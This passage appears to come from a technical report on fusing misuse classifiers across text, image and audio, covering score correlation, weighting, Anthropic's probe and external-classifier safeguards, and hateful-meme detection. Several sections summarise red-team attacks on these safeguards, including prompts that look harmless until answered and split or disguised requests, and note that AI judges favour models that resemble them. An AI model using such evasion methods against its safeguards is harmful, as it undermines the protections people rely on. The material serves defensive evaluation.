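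Correlation also makes the combined probability too extreme. In the example post, adding log-likelihood ratios of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.5 gave a 92% probability of misuse. If the three channels are equally informative and every pair has a within-class correlation of r, the correct total is the sum divided by 1 + 2r. At r = 0.2, the total falls from 7.0 to 5.0 and the probability falls to 60%. At r = 0.5, they fall to 3.5 and 25%. An operator who ignores the correlation and keeps a fixed log-odds threshold will therefore flag too many posts.

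### Correlation within a class

If two classifiers' scores are independent within each class, they are still correlated across a mixed dataset, because misuse raises both. When half the items are misuse and each classifier's mean score is 2 within-class standard deviations higher for misuse than for benign items, the overall correlation is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if the gap is 4 standard deviations, and falls to 0.04 if the gap stays at 2 but only 1% of items are misuse.

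The overall correlation therefore depends on the mix of items and rises with the quality of the classifiers. An operator who chose the pair with the lowest overall correlation could easily end up with two bad classifiers. Computing the correlation separately for misuse and benign items avoids this.

Within-class correlation often arises because some items are hard for every classifier. A harmless clip from a war game can have a violent caption, violent images and gunfire on the soundtrack, so the classifiers for all three channels score it too high. The correlation among benign items can differ from the correlation among misuse items, and the two have very different effects at a strict threshold.

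| Correlation among benign items | Correlation among misuse items | Detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 17% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% |

When benign scores rise together, more benign items get a high average, and the operator has to raise the threshold. Correlation among misuse items only widens the spread of misuse scores. The average misuse item in this example is below the threshold, so a wider spread puts slightly more misuse above it. The correlation among benign items therefore matters most, and operators have plenty of benign items on which to measure it.

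Two classifiers whose scores are weakly correlated can still share more false positives than expected at a strict threshold, because the correlation coefficient summarises all the scores, while the threshold depends on the highest benign ones. Suppose 1% of benign requests are security questions. Each classifier flags 10% of those and 0.01% of other benign requests, and the classifiers are independent within each group. The correlation between their flags across all benign requests is only 0.09. If the flags were fully independent, both classifiers would flag about one benign request in a million. Instead, they both flag about 100 in a million, nearly all of them security questions. An operator should therefore check the benign items that both classifiers score highly, as well as the coefficient.

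### Weak classifiers and poor ones

A second classifier can be much worse than the first and still be worth adding. If the separations are d₁ and d₂ and the correlation is r in both classes, the best weights are proportional to

d₁ − r × d₂ and d₂ − r × d₁

and the squared separation of the weighted sum is

(d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁ × d₂)/(1 − r²)

The next table shows the detection rates when different second classifiers are combined with a classifier that has a separation of 2, which detects 14% of misuse on its own. All detection rates are at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

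| Second classifier | Detects alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation 2, r = 0.9 | 14% | 15% | 15% (1:1) |
| Separation 1, r = 0 | 2% | 17% | 20% (2:1) |
| Separation 0.3, r = 0 | 0.3% | 7% | 14% (6.7:1) |
| Separation 1, r = 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 14% (1:0) |
| Separation 1, r = 0.8 | 2% | 7% | 20% (2:−1) |

Adding an independent classifier that detects only 2% of misuse alone helps more than adding one that detects 14% alone but nearly copies the existing classifier. A mediocre image classifier may therefore help a good text classifier more than a second good text classifier would.

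The poor classifier, with a separation of 0.3, barely improves detection even with the best weights. With equal weights, adding it halves the detection rate because it contributes as much noise as the good classifier and hardly any signal. If two classifiers are independent, combining them with equal weights beats using the better one alone only if the weaker one has at least 41% of the better one's separation. If their correlation is r = 0.5, the minimum is 73%.

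In the fourth row, the second classifier adds nothing to the first, although it can tell misuse from benign items by itself. This happens whenever d₂ equals r × d₁, because the second score is then equivalent to a scaled-down copy of the first score plus unrelated noise.

### Negative weights

In the last row, the separations are 2 and 1 and the correlation is 0.8, so the best weights are 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 and 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. The combiner subtracts the second classifier's score even though that classifier does detect misuse, and detection rises from 14% to 20%, the same rate the two classifiers would achieve if they were independent.

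Suppose both classifiers' scores rise when a post contains slang, which is about equally common in misuse and benign posts, and the weaker classifier responds mostly to the slang. Subtracting part of the weaker classifier's score from the stronger one's then removes more of the slang's effect than of the evidence of misuse.

The cancellation works only while the correlation stays near 0.8. If it falls to 0.5 and the operator keeps the same weights and threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, because the subtraction adds more noise than it removes. Forbidding negative weights would avoid this risk, but it would give the second classifier a weight of zero and return detection to 14%.

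Positive weights, by contrast, are vulnerable to a rise in correlation. If an operator sets the threshold for the average score of two independent classifiers and their correlation then rises to 0.5, the false-positive rate increases from 0.1% to 0.6%. Either way, the operator needs to recheck the threshold when traffic changes.

### What happens near the decision boundary

Tumer and Ghosh (1999), in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, derive a similar formula for overall error rates. Their classifiers estimate the probability of each class. Perfect estimates would put the boundary between two classes in the best possible place, leaving only the errors that are unavoidable with the available features. The rate of these errors is called the Bayes error. Mistakes in the estimates move the boundary, and the extra errors are proportional to the square of the distance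 it moves.

If N classifiers are unbiased, meaning that their estimates are right on average, and are equally noisy, averaging them multiplies the expected extra error by

(1 + δ(N − 1))/N

where δ is the average correlation between their estimation errors. Independent errors reduce the extra error by a factor of N, and identical errors don't reduce it at all. For two classifiers the factor is (1 + δ)/2, which is the variance of the average in the first derivation, with δ in place of r. The formula doesn't apply to the Bayes error, so the total error rate falls by less. Nor does averaging remove a bias that all the classifiers share.

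Tumer and Ghosh compute a correlation for each class and weight it by how common the class is. If 1% of posts are misuse, the benign class gets 99% of the weight. *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification* (2021) restates their result in the same form.

They tested the idea on sonar recordings of four underwater objects, using two feature sets and two types of small neural network, the multilayer perceptron and the radial basis function network. The table shows error rates on 823 test recordings after averaging seven networks.

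| Networks averaged | Correlation between errors | Better type of network alone | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons, first feature set | 0.89 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Radial networks, first feature set | 0.79 | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Both types, first feature set | 0.38 | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| Perceptrons, both feature sets | −0.06 | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Radial networks, both feature sets | −0.21 | 6.8% | 3.4% |

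Mixing perceptrons with radial networks on the same features halved the correlation but did not improve on averaging radial networks alone, probably because the perceptrons were less accurate. Using both feature sets halved the error rate, even though radial networks had an error rate of 10.9% on the second set alone.

The formula probably understates the value of a new channel because it treats the Bayes error as fixed. A picture can lower the Bayes error by adding evidence that isn't in the caption. The sonar results fit this explanation, although the experiment can't separate the effect of new information from the effect of less correlated errors.

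Developers can deliberately lower the correlation between classifiers' errors, for instance by training each classifier on a different part of the data. In *Error Correlation and Error Reduction in Ensemble Classifiers* (1996), Tumer and Ghosh report pitfalls as well as benefits from doing this, especially when data are scarce. A classifier trained on less data is usually less accurate, and that loss can cancel the gain from combining classifiers.

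### Diversity measures

In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) tested whether it helps to choose base classifiers by how much they disagree. They compared ten measures of diversity, all of which use only whether each classifier was right or wrong on each item. For example, the disagreement measure is the share of items on which exactly one of two classifiers is right, and the double-fault measure is the share on which both are wrong.

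The first experiments used simulated teams of three, five or nine classifiers. Within each team, the classifiers were about equally accurate, and every pair was about equally dependent. Under these conditions, each diversity measure correlated strongly with the amount by which a majority vote beat the best single classifier. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value.

The relationship weakened once pairs of classifiers could differ in how dependent they were. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways three classifiers could each be right on 18 of 30 items, and the rank correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. In one of these teams, the majority vote was right on only 17 items, one fewer than each classifier alone, even though the classifiers' errors were slightly negatively correlated on average, which should be ideal. All three classifiers were right on seven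 items, where two would have been enough, and only one was right on 13 others, where the other two outvoted it.

In an experiment on real data, Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that diversity measures had "no useful predictive value". They divided ten features of breast tumours from 569 patients among three classifiers in every possible way for two choices of group size, and built 14,700 teams. Across eight ways of combining the outputs, no diversity measure had a correlation above 0.47 with the improvement over the best classifier, and many correlations were below 0.2. However, the improvements were small, which makes them hard for any measure to predict.

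In the normal-distribution example, with separations of 2 and 1, the best combination detects 20% at correlations of 0 and 0.8 but 14% at 0.5. Predicting the gain therefore requires knowing each classifier's quality and the combiner's weights as well as the correlation. An operator with labelled held-out posts can skip the diversity measures, fit the combiner, and compare its detection rate with the best single classifier's at the same false-positive rate.

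Kuncheva and Whitaker also criticise Tumer and Ghosh's derivation for assuming that a classifier's errors in estimating the probabilities of different classes are independent. The estimates must add up to 1, so raising one lowers another. Nobody had shown whether this dependence makes much difference to the result.

### Anthropic's probe and external classifier

The best-documented example in safeguards for language models is the combination of a probe and an external classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al., ICLR 2026). Before building the production system described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a small external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small one about a third of that size.

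The test data were about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people hired or rewarded to attack the system, tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed training data. A language model graded how harmful each response was, and an attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point during the response. Cunningham and colleagues set every threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This holds the false-positive rate constant across the comparison, at least for ordinary conversations.

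The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the extra-small classifier and nearly as few as the small one. Combining the probe with the small classifier gave the best result, clearly beating either one alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although it cost more to run.

To explain the difference, Cunningham and colleagues computed rank correlations between the classifiers' scores on the red-team exchanges. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two external classifiers. All of them were trained on the same distribution of examples, so the lower correlation probably arises because the probe reads activations while the external classifiers read the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the two types as complementary.

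The explanation is plausible, but the correlation covers only attack attempts. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the correlation among benign conversations usually matters more, and the paper doesn't report it. The probe did flag more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so an operator with many chemists among its users might find the probe less attractive than the WildChat results suggest.

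The researchers chose each pair's weights to stop the most attacks on the test set itself, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This bias is probably small for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights, which require no tuning, worked nearly as well. In theory, two equally good classifiers should get near-equal weights however correlated they are, so near-equal weights are not evidence that their errors are independent.

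The test set was also static. Its attacks came from people trying to defeat other systems, but someone attacking this combination could look for prompts that both classifiers miss. The comparison between the best systems also depends on at most about 100 missed exchanges (1.4% of 7,000). Some of these may be variations on the same attack, which would make the effective sample smaller.

### The production system

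The production system combines scores for only 5.5% of traffic, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the external classifier at 0.45. The normal-distribution example suggests that limiting the second classifier to so little traffic may reduce detection only slightly. With two independent classifiers of separation 2, detection falls from 40% to about 36% when the second classifier is run only on the 5.5% of benign items with the highest first scores and on any misuse above the same cut-off. This also removes a few false positives.

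The system's 0.05% flag rate comes from a shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and scored real traffic without blocking anything. Some of those flags may have been correct, so this isn't strictly a false-positive rate. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Red-teamers also attacked the system directly, making about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000. They had to find a single method that worked on eight questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no method that got answers to all eight at that level of detail.

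The table compares this with earlier Anthropic systems. The intervals assume that discoveries occur at random at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10–32) | 0.073% |
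| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1–32) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3–21) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe and external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, but red-teamers found only one vulnerability in it, which is too few to show that it is the most robust. Its interval overlaps all the others, which doesn't rule out a difference, so it is better to compare the counts directly. If the probe system were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two external classifiers, and red-teamers found six vulnerabilities across the two, at most one would be in the probe system about half the time. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest system, with 14 found across the two, the chance would be about 15%.

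The guarded models also differed between tests, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the reward structure before testing the last two systems. It also began giving red-teamers sample questions and grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. The newest system refused more production traffic than the cascade of external classifiers did, so part of any gain in robustness could come from a lower threshold. Attempts are not independent trials, because a skilled attacker may use thousands of them to refine one idea.

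The saving in computation is much better established. The system with the probe uses about an eighth as much computation as the cascade of external classifiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The static test has its own limits, but it is better evidence than the vulnerability counts are that combining the probe with an external classifier improves detection.

### Errors that language models share

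Many operators now build base classifiers from language models, but buying them from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
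|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these factors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Buying models from two vendors therefore does not guarantee that they will make different errors.

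This measure doesn't transfer directly to misuse detection. With only two possible answers, "misuse" and "benign", two classifiers that are both wrong must give the same answer, so it is more useful to measure how often they are wrong on the same item. Some agreement between wrong answers is also natural in multiple-choice tests, because one wrong answer may be much more tempting than the others.

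Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also works for two classes. It compares the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two misuse classifiers are each right on 90% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of items instead of 1%. The full version of the measure also uses the models' probabilities.

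Goel and colleagues measured similarity among 130 models, grouped by accuracy, and compared only models from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. This is a correlation, and they don't claim to know its cause.

More accurate models can be a good choice even when their errors are similar. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted various positions, and simulated a labour market in which firms hired according to the ratings. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each of several AI companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random. Their higher accuracy outweighed the lost diversity, as it can for two classifiers with large separations.

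In a simulation using the same data, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had each chosen applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. Similarly, a tenth language model added to nine similar ones is unlikely to catch much of what the others miss.

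Shared errors can also distort the evaluation of a combiner. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. An operator who uses a language model to label posts could have the same problem. A base classifier that makes the same mistakes as the labelling model would appear more accurate than it is, and the combiner would give it too much weight. Checking a sample of the labels by hand, particularly where the base classifiers disagree, would reveal some of this bias. The sample should also include posts on which all the classifiers agree, because they and the labelling model may be making the same mistake.

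Both studies used multiple-choice questions for their main measurements, and the newest models in the hiring simulation date from 2024. Classifiers trained to detect misuse could have more correlated errors than these general models, because developers often train them on similar examples. Their errors could also be less correlated if they take input from different channels. Anthropic's comparison, in which a probe added more than a second external classifier did, is consistent with the second possibility, but it covers only one company's models and one kind of misuse.

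## Harm that no single channel shows

Combining separate scores works when at least one channel contains some evidence of misuse. But some posts are harmful only because of how the caption relates to the picture, as in these four invented examples.

| Caption | Photograph | Post |
|---|---|---|
| "This is where refugees belong" | A classroom | Harmless |
| "This is where refugees belong" | A rubbish tip | Hateful |
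| "This is no place for refugees" | A classroom | Hateful |
| "This is no place for refugees" | A rubbish tip | Harmless |

The last post is a plea for better housing. Suppose the two hateful posts are equally common, and so are the two harmless ones. Each caption and each photograph then appears in half the hateful posts and half the harmless ones, so each has a log-likelihood ratio of 0, whatever the base rate.

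A well-calibrated text classifier would therefore give both captions the same score, and a well-calibrated image classifier would do the same for both photographs. Any combiner, however flexible, would receive the same two scores for all four posts and could not tell them apart.

A real classifier is not perfectly calibrated and might happen to score the second caption slightly higher. A flexible combiner could then memorise the four posts by using the scores to tell the captions apart, but that would not help with other captions that have similar scores. A weighted sum couldn't even memorise the four posts. If the captions contribute t₁ and t₂ to the sum and the photographs contribute v₁ and v₂, the hateful posts score t₁ + v₂ and t₂ + v₁, and the harmless ones score t₁ + v₁ and t₂ + v₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the two hateful posts can't both be above a threshold while the two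 harmless ones are below it.

### Redundant, unique and joint information

In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) divide the information that two channels carry about a label into four amounts, measured in bits:

- redundant information, which either channel provides
- information unique to the first channel
- information unique to the second channel
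- joint information, or synergy, which appears only when the channels are read together

The equations in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) show that a classifier that sees one channel can use the information unique to that channel and the information it shares with other channels, but not the information that appears only when channels are combined.

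Liang and colleagues measure joint information by keeping each channel's relationship to the label fixed and considering every way the two channels could occur together. They find the arrangement in which the channels provide the least information about the label. Joint information is how much more the channels provide in the real data. In the four-post example, if half the posts are hateful, the label carries one bit, and all of it is joint information.

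Late fusion can work even when the channels carry joint information. If only the second post in the table were hateful and all four were equally common, the channels would carry 0.31 bits of redundant information and 0.5 bits of joint information. A combiner could still find the hateful post by giving one point for its caption and one for its photograph, then flagging any post with two points. Two independent, equally good classifiers with normally distributed scores also have some joint information, even though a plain sum is the best way to combine them. Joint information is therefore a warning sign, but an operator can't use it to work out how much a sum of scores would miss.

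None of the datasets that Liang and colleagues measured concerns misuse, and the share of information that was joint varied widely among them. It was about 0.30 of 0.46 bits in clips labelled for sarcasm, but 0.04 of 0.82 bits in videos labelled for sentiment. The high share for sarcasm makes sense because sarcastic words often contradict the tone of voice. Human raters could not confirm the sarcasm estimate, because they hardly agreed with one another about how much of the information was joint.

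Liang and colleagues also created artificial data in which the label depended only on joint information. Models that add up separate outputs were right 66% of the time, compared with 74% for the best models designed to capture interactions. Simple early fusion was right only 56% of the time, so giving one model both channels does not guarantee that it will learn how they interact.

### The Hateful Memes challenge

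Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built a dataset at Facebook to test whether classifiers could read a picture and its caption together. Their illustration, a meme that is mean rather than hateful, puts the words "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. Changing the picture to roses makes the meme harmless, as does changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell". They call such minimally changed versions benign confounders.

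Annotators started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. They discarded memes that contained slurs, since the text alone shows that those are hateful, and rebuilt the rest with licensed stock photographs. For each hateful meme, they looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make it harmless. The dataset contains 10,000 memes, which took an average of 27 minutes each to produce.

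Half the test set is hateful. Hateful memes that have benign confounders for both the picture and the text make up 40% of the test set, and memes that are hateful through one channel alone make up 10%. The other half is harmless and consists of the benign confounders (40%) and unrelated memes (10%).

The table shows the 2020 results. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

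| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, two versions | 52–53% | 0.54–0.58 |
| Text only | 62.8% | 0.690 |
| Late fusion (average of the two scores) | 63.2% | 0.693 |
| Image and text features joined in one list | 61.5% | 0.678 |
| Best joint model | 69.5% | 0.754 |
| People | 84.7% | – |

Late fusion beat the text classifier by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. Learned weights would probably not have helped much, because the image classifier was barely better than guessing. The best joint model scored six points higher than late fusion but still far lower than people.

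The skunk memes don't form the full four-post pattern, because a remark about skunks over a picture of roses would also be harmless. A sum of scores could therefore separate the harmful meme from the harmless ones in principle, but the text classifier would have to give a raised score to "love the way you smell today", which is harmless with almost any picture.

In the competition that followed, Velioglu and Rose (2020) combined several joint models and came third of 3,173 participants, with 76.5% accuracy on a new test set. They describe their method in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*.

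By September 2026, the best published results were close to the human figure. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used several stages to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text.

| Training for the task | Accuracy on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Labels only | 75.6% |
| Background knowledge, then labels | 81.9% |
| Background knowledge, labels, then extra training on uncertain memes | 83.5% |

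The background knowledge consisted of explanations that language models wrote with the help of Wikipedia. They described what each meme's text and picture meant and how the two worked together. Adding these explanations improved accuracy by six points over training on labels alone. Without any training for the task, the same joint model did about as well as late fusion had in 2020.

Xu and colleagues compare their system with other recent ones on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Their system scored 83.4. The previous best, *ExPO-HM* by Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), scored 81.1, and a model ten times larger but not trained for the task scored 75.8.

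These results don't show that machines now match people at this task. The dataset has more than one test set, so the comparison with 84.7% is approximate. Its memes have been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on them. Xu and colleagues also left out closed commercial models, whose safety filters may block hateful memes.

In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained a joint model that matches individual words to parts of the image. On HarMeme, a dataset of memes about COVID-19, it had an AUROC of 0.929 and did better than the text-only, image-only and other joint models they compared it with.

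### Why fusion worked on videos and not on memes

Koushik and colleagues' results with joined embeddings depended heavily on the type of content. Their video dataset, HateMM, has 1,083 videos from BitChute, a lightly moderated platform.

| Channels used | F1 on hateful videos |
|---|---|
| Text (transcribed speech) | 0.786 |
| Audio | 0.730 |
| Images | 0.738 |
| Text and audio | 0.778 |
| Text and images | 0.819 |
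| Audio and images | 0.803 |
| All three | 0.848 |

The classifiers did well when hate was explicit in at least one channel, such as the soundtrack of a video with harmless images. The dataset's videos came from searches for hateful terms, which favour explicit hate.

Fusion accounts for only part of the improvement over earlier work. The earlier best score, using all three channels, was 0.749. The text channel alone now beats that, partly because of a better speech transcriber. Fusion raised the score from 0.786 to 0.848, though the test set had only 217 videos.

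On Hateful Memes, the same method had an AUROC of 0.615, while the joint models that Koushik and colleagues cite reached 0.858 to 0.892. The method did worse than the 2020 text classifier, which scored 0.690, so its encoders or training were probably weak for this task, and the missing interactions can't explain the whole gap. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026), which learns how much weight to give the image and text embeddings for each meme, reached only 0.66.

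### The additive-projection test

A joint model that beats late fusion may simply be better at reading each channel separately. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test that distinguishes better reading from real use of interactions. It takes a trained joint model and finds the sum of a text score and an image score that comes closest to the model's own outputs:

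1. Take N test posts and run the model on every text with every image, including pairs that never occurred together. This gives N² outputs.
2. For each text, average the outputs over all images. This is the text's score.
3. For each image, average the outputs over all texts. This is the image's score.
4. For each real post, add its text score and image score, and subtract the average of all N² outputs.
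5. Compare the accuracy of these sums with the accuracy of the original model.

If accuracy stays the same, the interactions the model learned between captions and photographs did not help it on those posts. For the four posts about refugees, a perfect joint model might output +1 for hateful posts and −1 for harmless ones. Its outputs then average 0 for every caption and every photograph, so all four sums are 0 and accuracy falls to chance.

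Hessel and Lee first checked the test on data that require interactions. On an artificial task, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, where guessing gives 50%. On a set of questions about pictures, designed so that neither the question nor the picture alone is enough to give the answer, a joint model's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%.

They then tried seven ordinary tasks with posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, such as predicting sentiment or popularity. On six of them, removing the interactions barely reduced performance. In one sentiment task, the best joint model got 80.9% right, its projected version 80.7%, and a simple linear model 76.1%. Almost all of the joint model's advantage over the linear model therefore came from making better use of each channel separately, rather than from interactions between them.

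Such a result doesn't prove that a task needs no interactions, because the joint models may have had too little data to learn them, as Hessel and Lee point out. The seven tasks also did not include misuse detection or Hateful Memes. A sum of scores can reproduce only some rules. With one yes-or-no feature per channel, it can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules, all except the four-post pattern and its reverse. With three such features per channel, Hessel and Lee tried more than five million random rules and found none that a sum could reproduce exactly.

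An operator with a joint model can run this test on its own traffic before deciding whether separate classifiers would be enough. Testing 1,000 posts takes a million model runs, but the operator can instead test repeated samples of 500 posts, which take 250,000 runs each. It should compare detection rates at the false-positive rate it uses. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because if only a few per cent of misuse depends on both channels, missing all of it would barely change that figure.

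### Reading a prompt and its answer together

The same problem can arise with text alone. Anthropic's earlier safeguard had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Red-teamers found prompts that looked harmless until the model began to answer, and answers that looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a single classifier that reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes. They used their existing prompt classifier for this, with no special training.

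| | Separate classifiers | One classifier for both |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Red-teaming attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such a jailbreak | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The joint classifier had less than half the rate of vulnerabilities, but only 15 were found across both systems. The 95% Poisson intervals for the two rates, given earlier, overlap almost completely. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the joint classifier, which was tested less, would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

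The systems also differed in the model they guarded and the size of their classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of guarded model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Classifier size is a more serious problem for the comparison, because some of the improvement may have come from using a larger model. The separate answer classifier was smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5, while the joint system used Haiku 3.5 to read both prompt and answer, which made it about 50% more expensive.

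A stricter threshold is unlikely to explain the difference, because Cunningham and colleagues set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The comparison weakly supports reading prompts and answers together. A stronger reason to do so is that a classifier given only the answer cannot determine what a code word in the prompt stood for.

Disguising a request also gives the attacker less accurate answers. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

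### Replacing separate classifiers, or adding a joint one

One way to catch joint harm is to replace late fusion with a guard model that accepts every channel. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes one from the company FutureAGI that takes text, images and audio. Its training data show that a model can accept several channels without learning how they interact.

The developers deliberately left out images paired with separate captions, although they kept memes with words printed on the picture. They made the audio with a speech program that read texts aloud in various emotional tones, and each recording kept the label of its text. The training data therefore contained no examples in which tone of voice turned harmless words into a threat. An operator considering a guard model should ask whether its training data included items that are harmful only in combination.

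Channels can also overlap. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) reports that an image-only classifier based on CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions, did much better on memes than a text-only one. This is probably because it could read the words on the picture. For memes like these, an "image" classifier may already combine image and text.

Replacing the separate classifiers with one model gives up advantages such as using single-channel labels and updating one classifier at a time. Labels for joint harm also take a long time to produce, judging by the 27 minutes spent per meme.

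Adding a joint classifier as one more input to the combiner keeps those advantages, but the joint classifier then has to supply all the evidence on posts like the four about refugees. At a base rate of 1%, it needs a log-likelihood ratio of 4.60 to bring such a post to even odds. If errors are equally common in both classes, a flag from a classifier with 83.5% accuracy on Hateful Memes has a likelihood ratio of only about 5, or 1.6 as a logarithm, which raises the probability of misuse from 1% to 5%. A stricter threshold would give stronger evidence but catch fewer memes. Ordinary traffic should also be easier to classify, because most harmless posts are not near-copies of hateful ones.

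The combiner may also give the joint classifier too little weight. On most misuse, the joint classifier's score will be correlated with the text and image scores because they come from the same inputs, so logistic regression might give it a weight of 0.5. Suppose a post has log-likelihood ratios of 0 from the text and image classifiers and 6 from the joint one. With a weight of 0.5, the post's log-odds are −4.60 + 3 = −1.60, a probability of 17%, and the system misses it. With a weight of 1, the probability would be 80%.

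The operator can avoid this by also flagging any post that exceeds a separate threshold on the joint score. The extra flags count toward the false-positive limit. If that limit is 0.1% and the operator splits it equally between the two rules, two independent classifiers with a separation of 2 detect 32% of ordinary misuse instead of 40%. If the joint classifier detects half of the harm that needs both channels, the change catches more misuse overall when such harm is more than about 13% of all misuse. The required share is lower if the joint classifier also catches ordinary misuse that the others miss.

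A cascade reduces the compute a joint classifier needs, but it would miss most of this harm if its first stage relied on separate scores. Those scores cannot distinguish the refugee posts from harmless ones, so a first stage that sends 5.5% of harmless posts to the second stage would send only about 5.5% of the refugee posts. Anthropic's production system avoids this because its probe uses the activations of a model that has already processed the prompt. A social media platform would need a small joint model in the first stage.

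The share of harm that is recognizable only from the caption and picture together varies between platforms. Hateful Memes can't provide an estimate because its proportions were set by design. An operator can measure the share by giving a random sample of posts to three groups of reviewers, one seeing only the captions, one only the pictures, and one the whole posts. The sample has to be random because posts flagged by the existing classifiers would leave out most of this harm.

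## What happens when a channel is missing

Suppose the image classifier returns no score for the example post. The text and audio still contribute 3.0 and 1.5, so the log-odds of misuse are −4.60 + 4.5 = −0.10. The post narrowly misses the threshold of 0, although it had a 92% probability of misuse when the image was included. The log-odds are correctly lower, because two channels provide less evidence than three.

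The error is much larger if the software fills the empty field with a small probability. If it writes 0.001, the log-odds for the image are −6.91. Subtracting the prior log-odds of −4.60 leaves a log-likelihood ratio of −2.31, so the missing image counts as fairly strong evidence that the post is benign. Writing 0.5 to mean "don't know" causes the opposite error. When 1% of posts are misuse, a probability of 0.5 counts as strong evidence of misuse, whereas the base rate of 0.01 adds no evidence either way.

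| Input for the image | Log-likelihood ratio | Combined log-odds | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its real score | 2.5 | 2.40 | 92% |
| The neutral value | 0 | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| A probability of 0.001 | −2.31 | −2.41 | 8% |
| A probability of 0.5 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 99% |

### Why channels go missing

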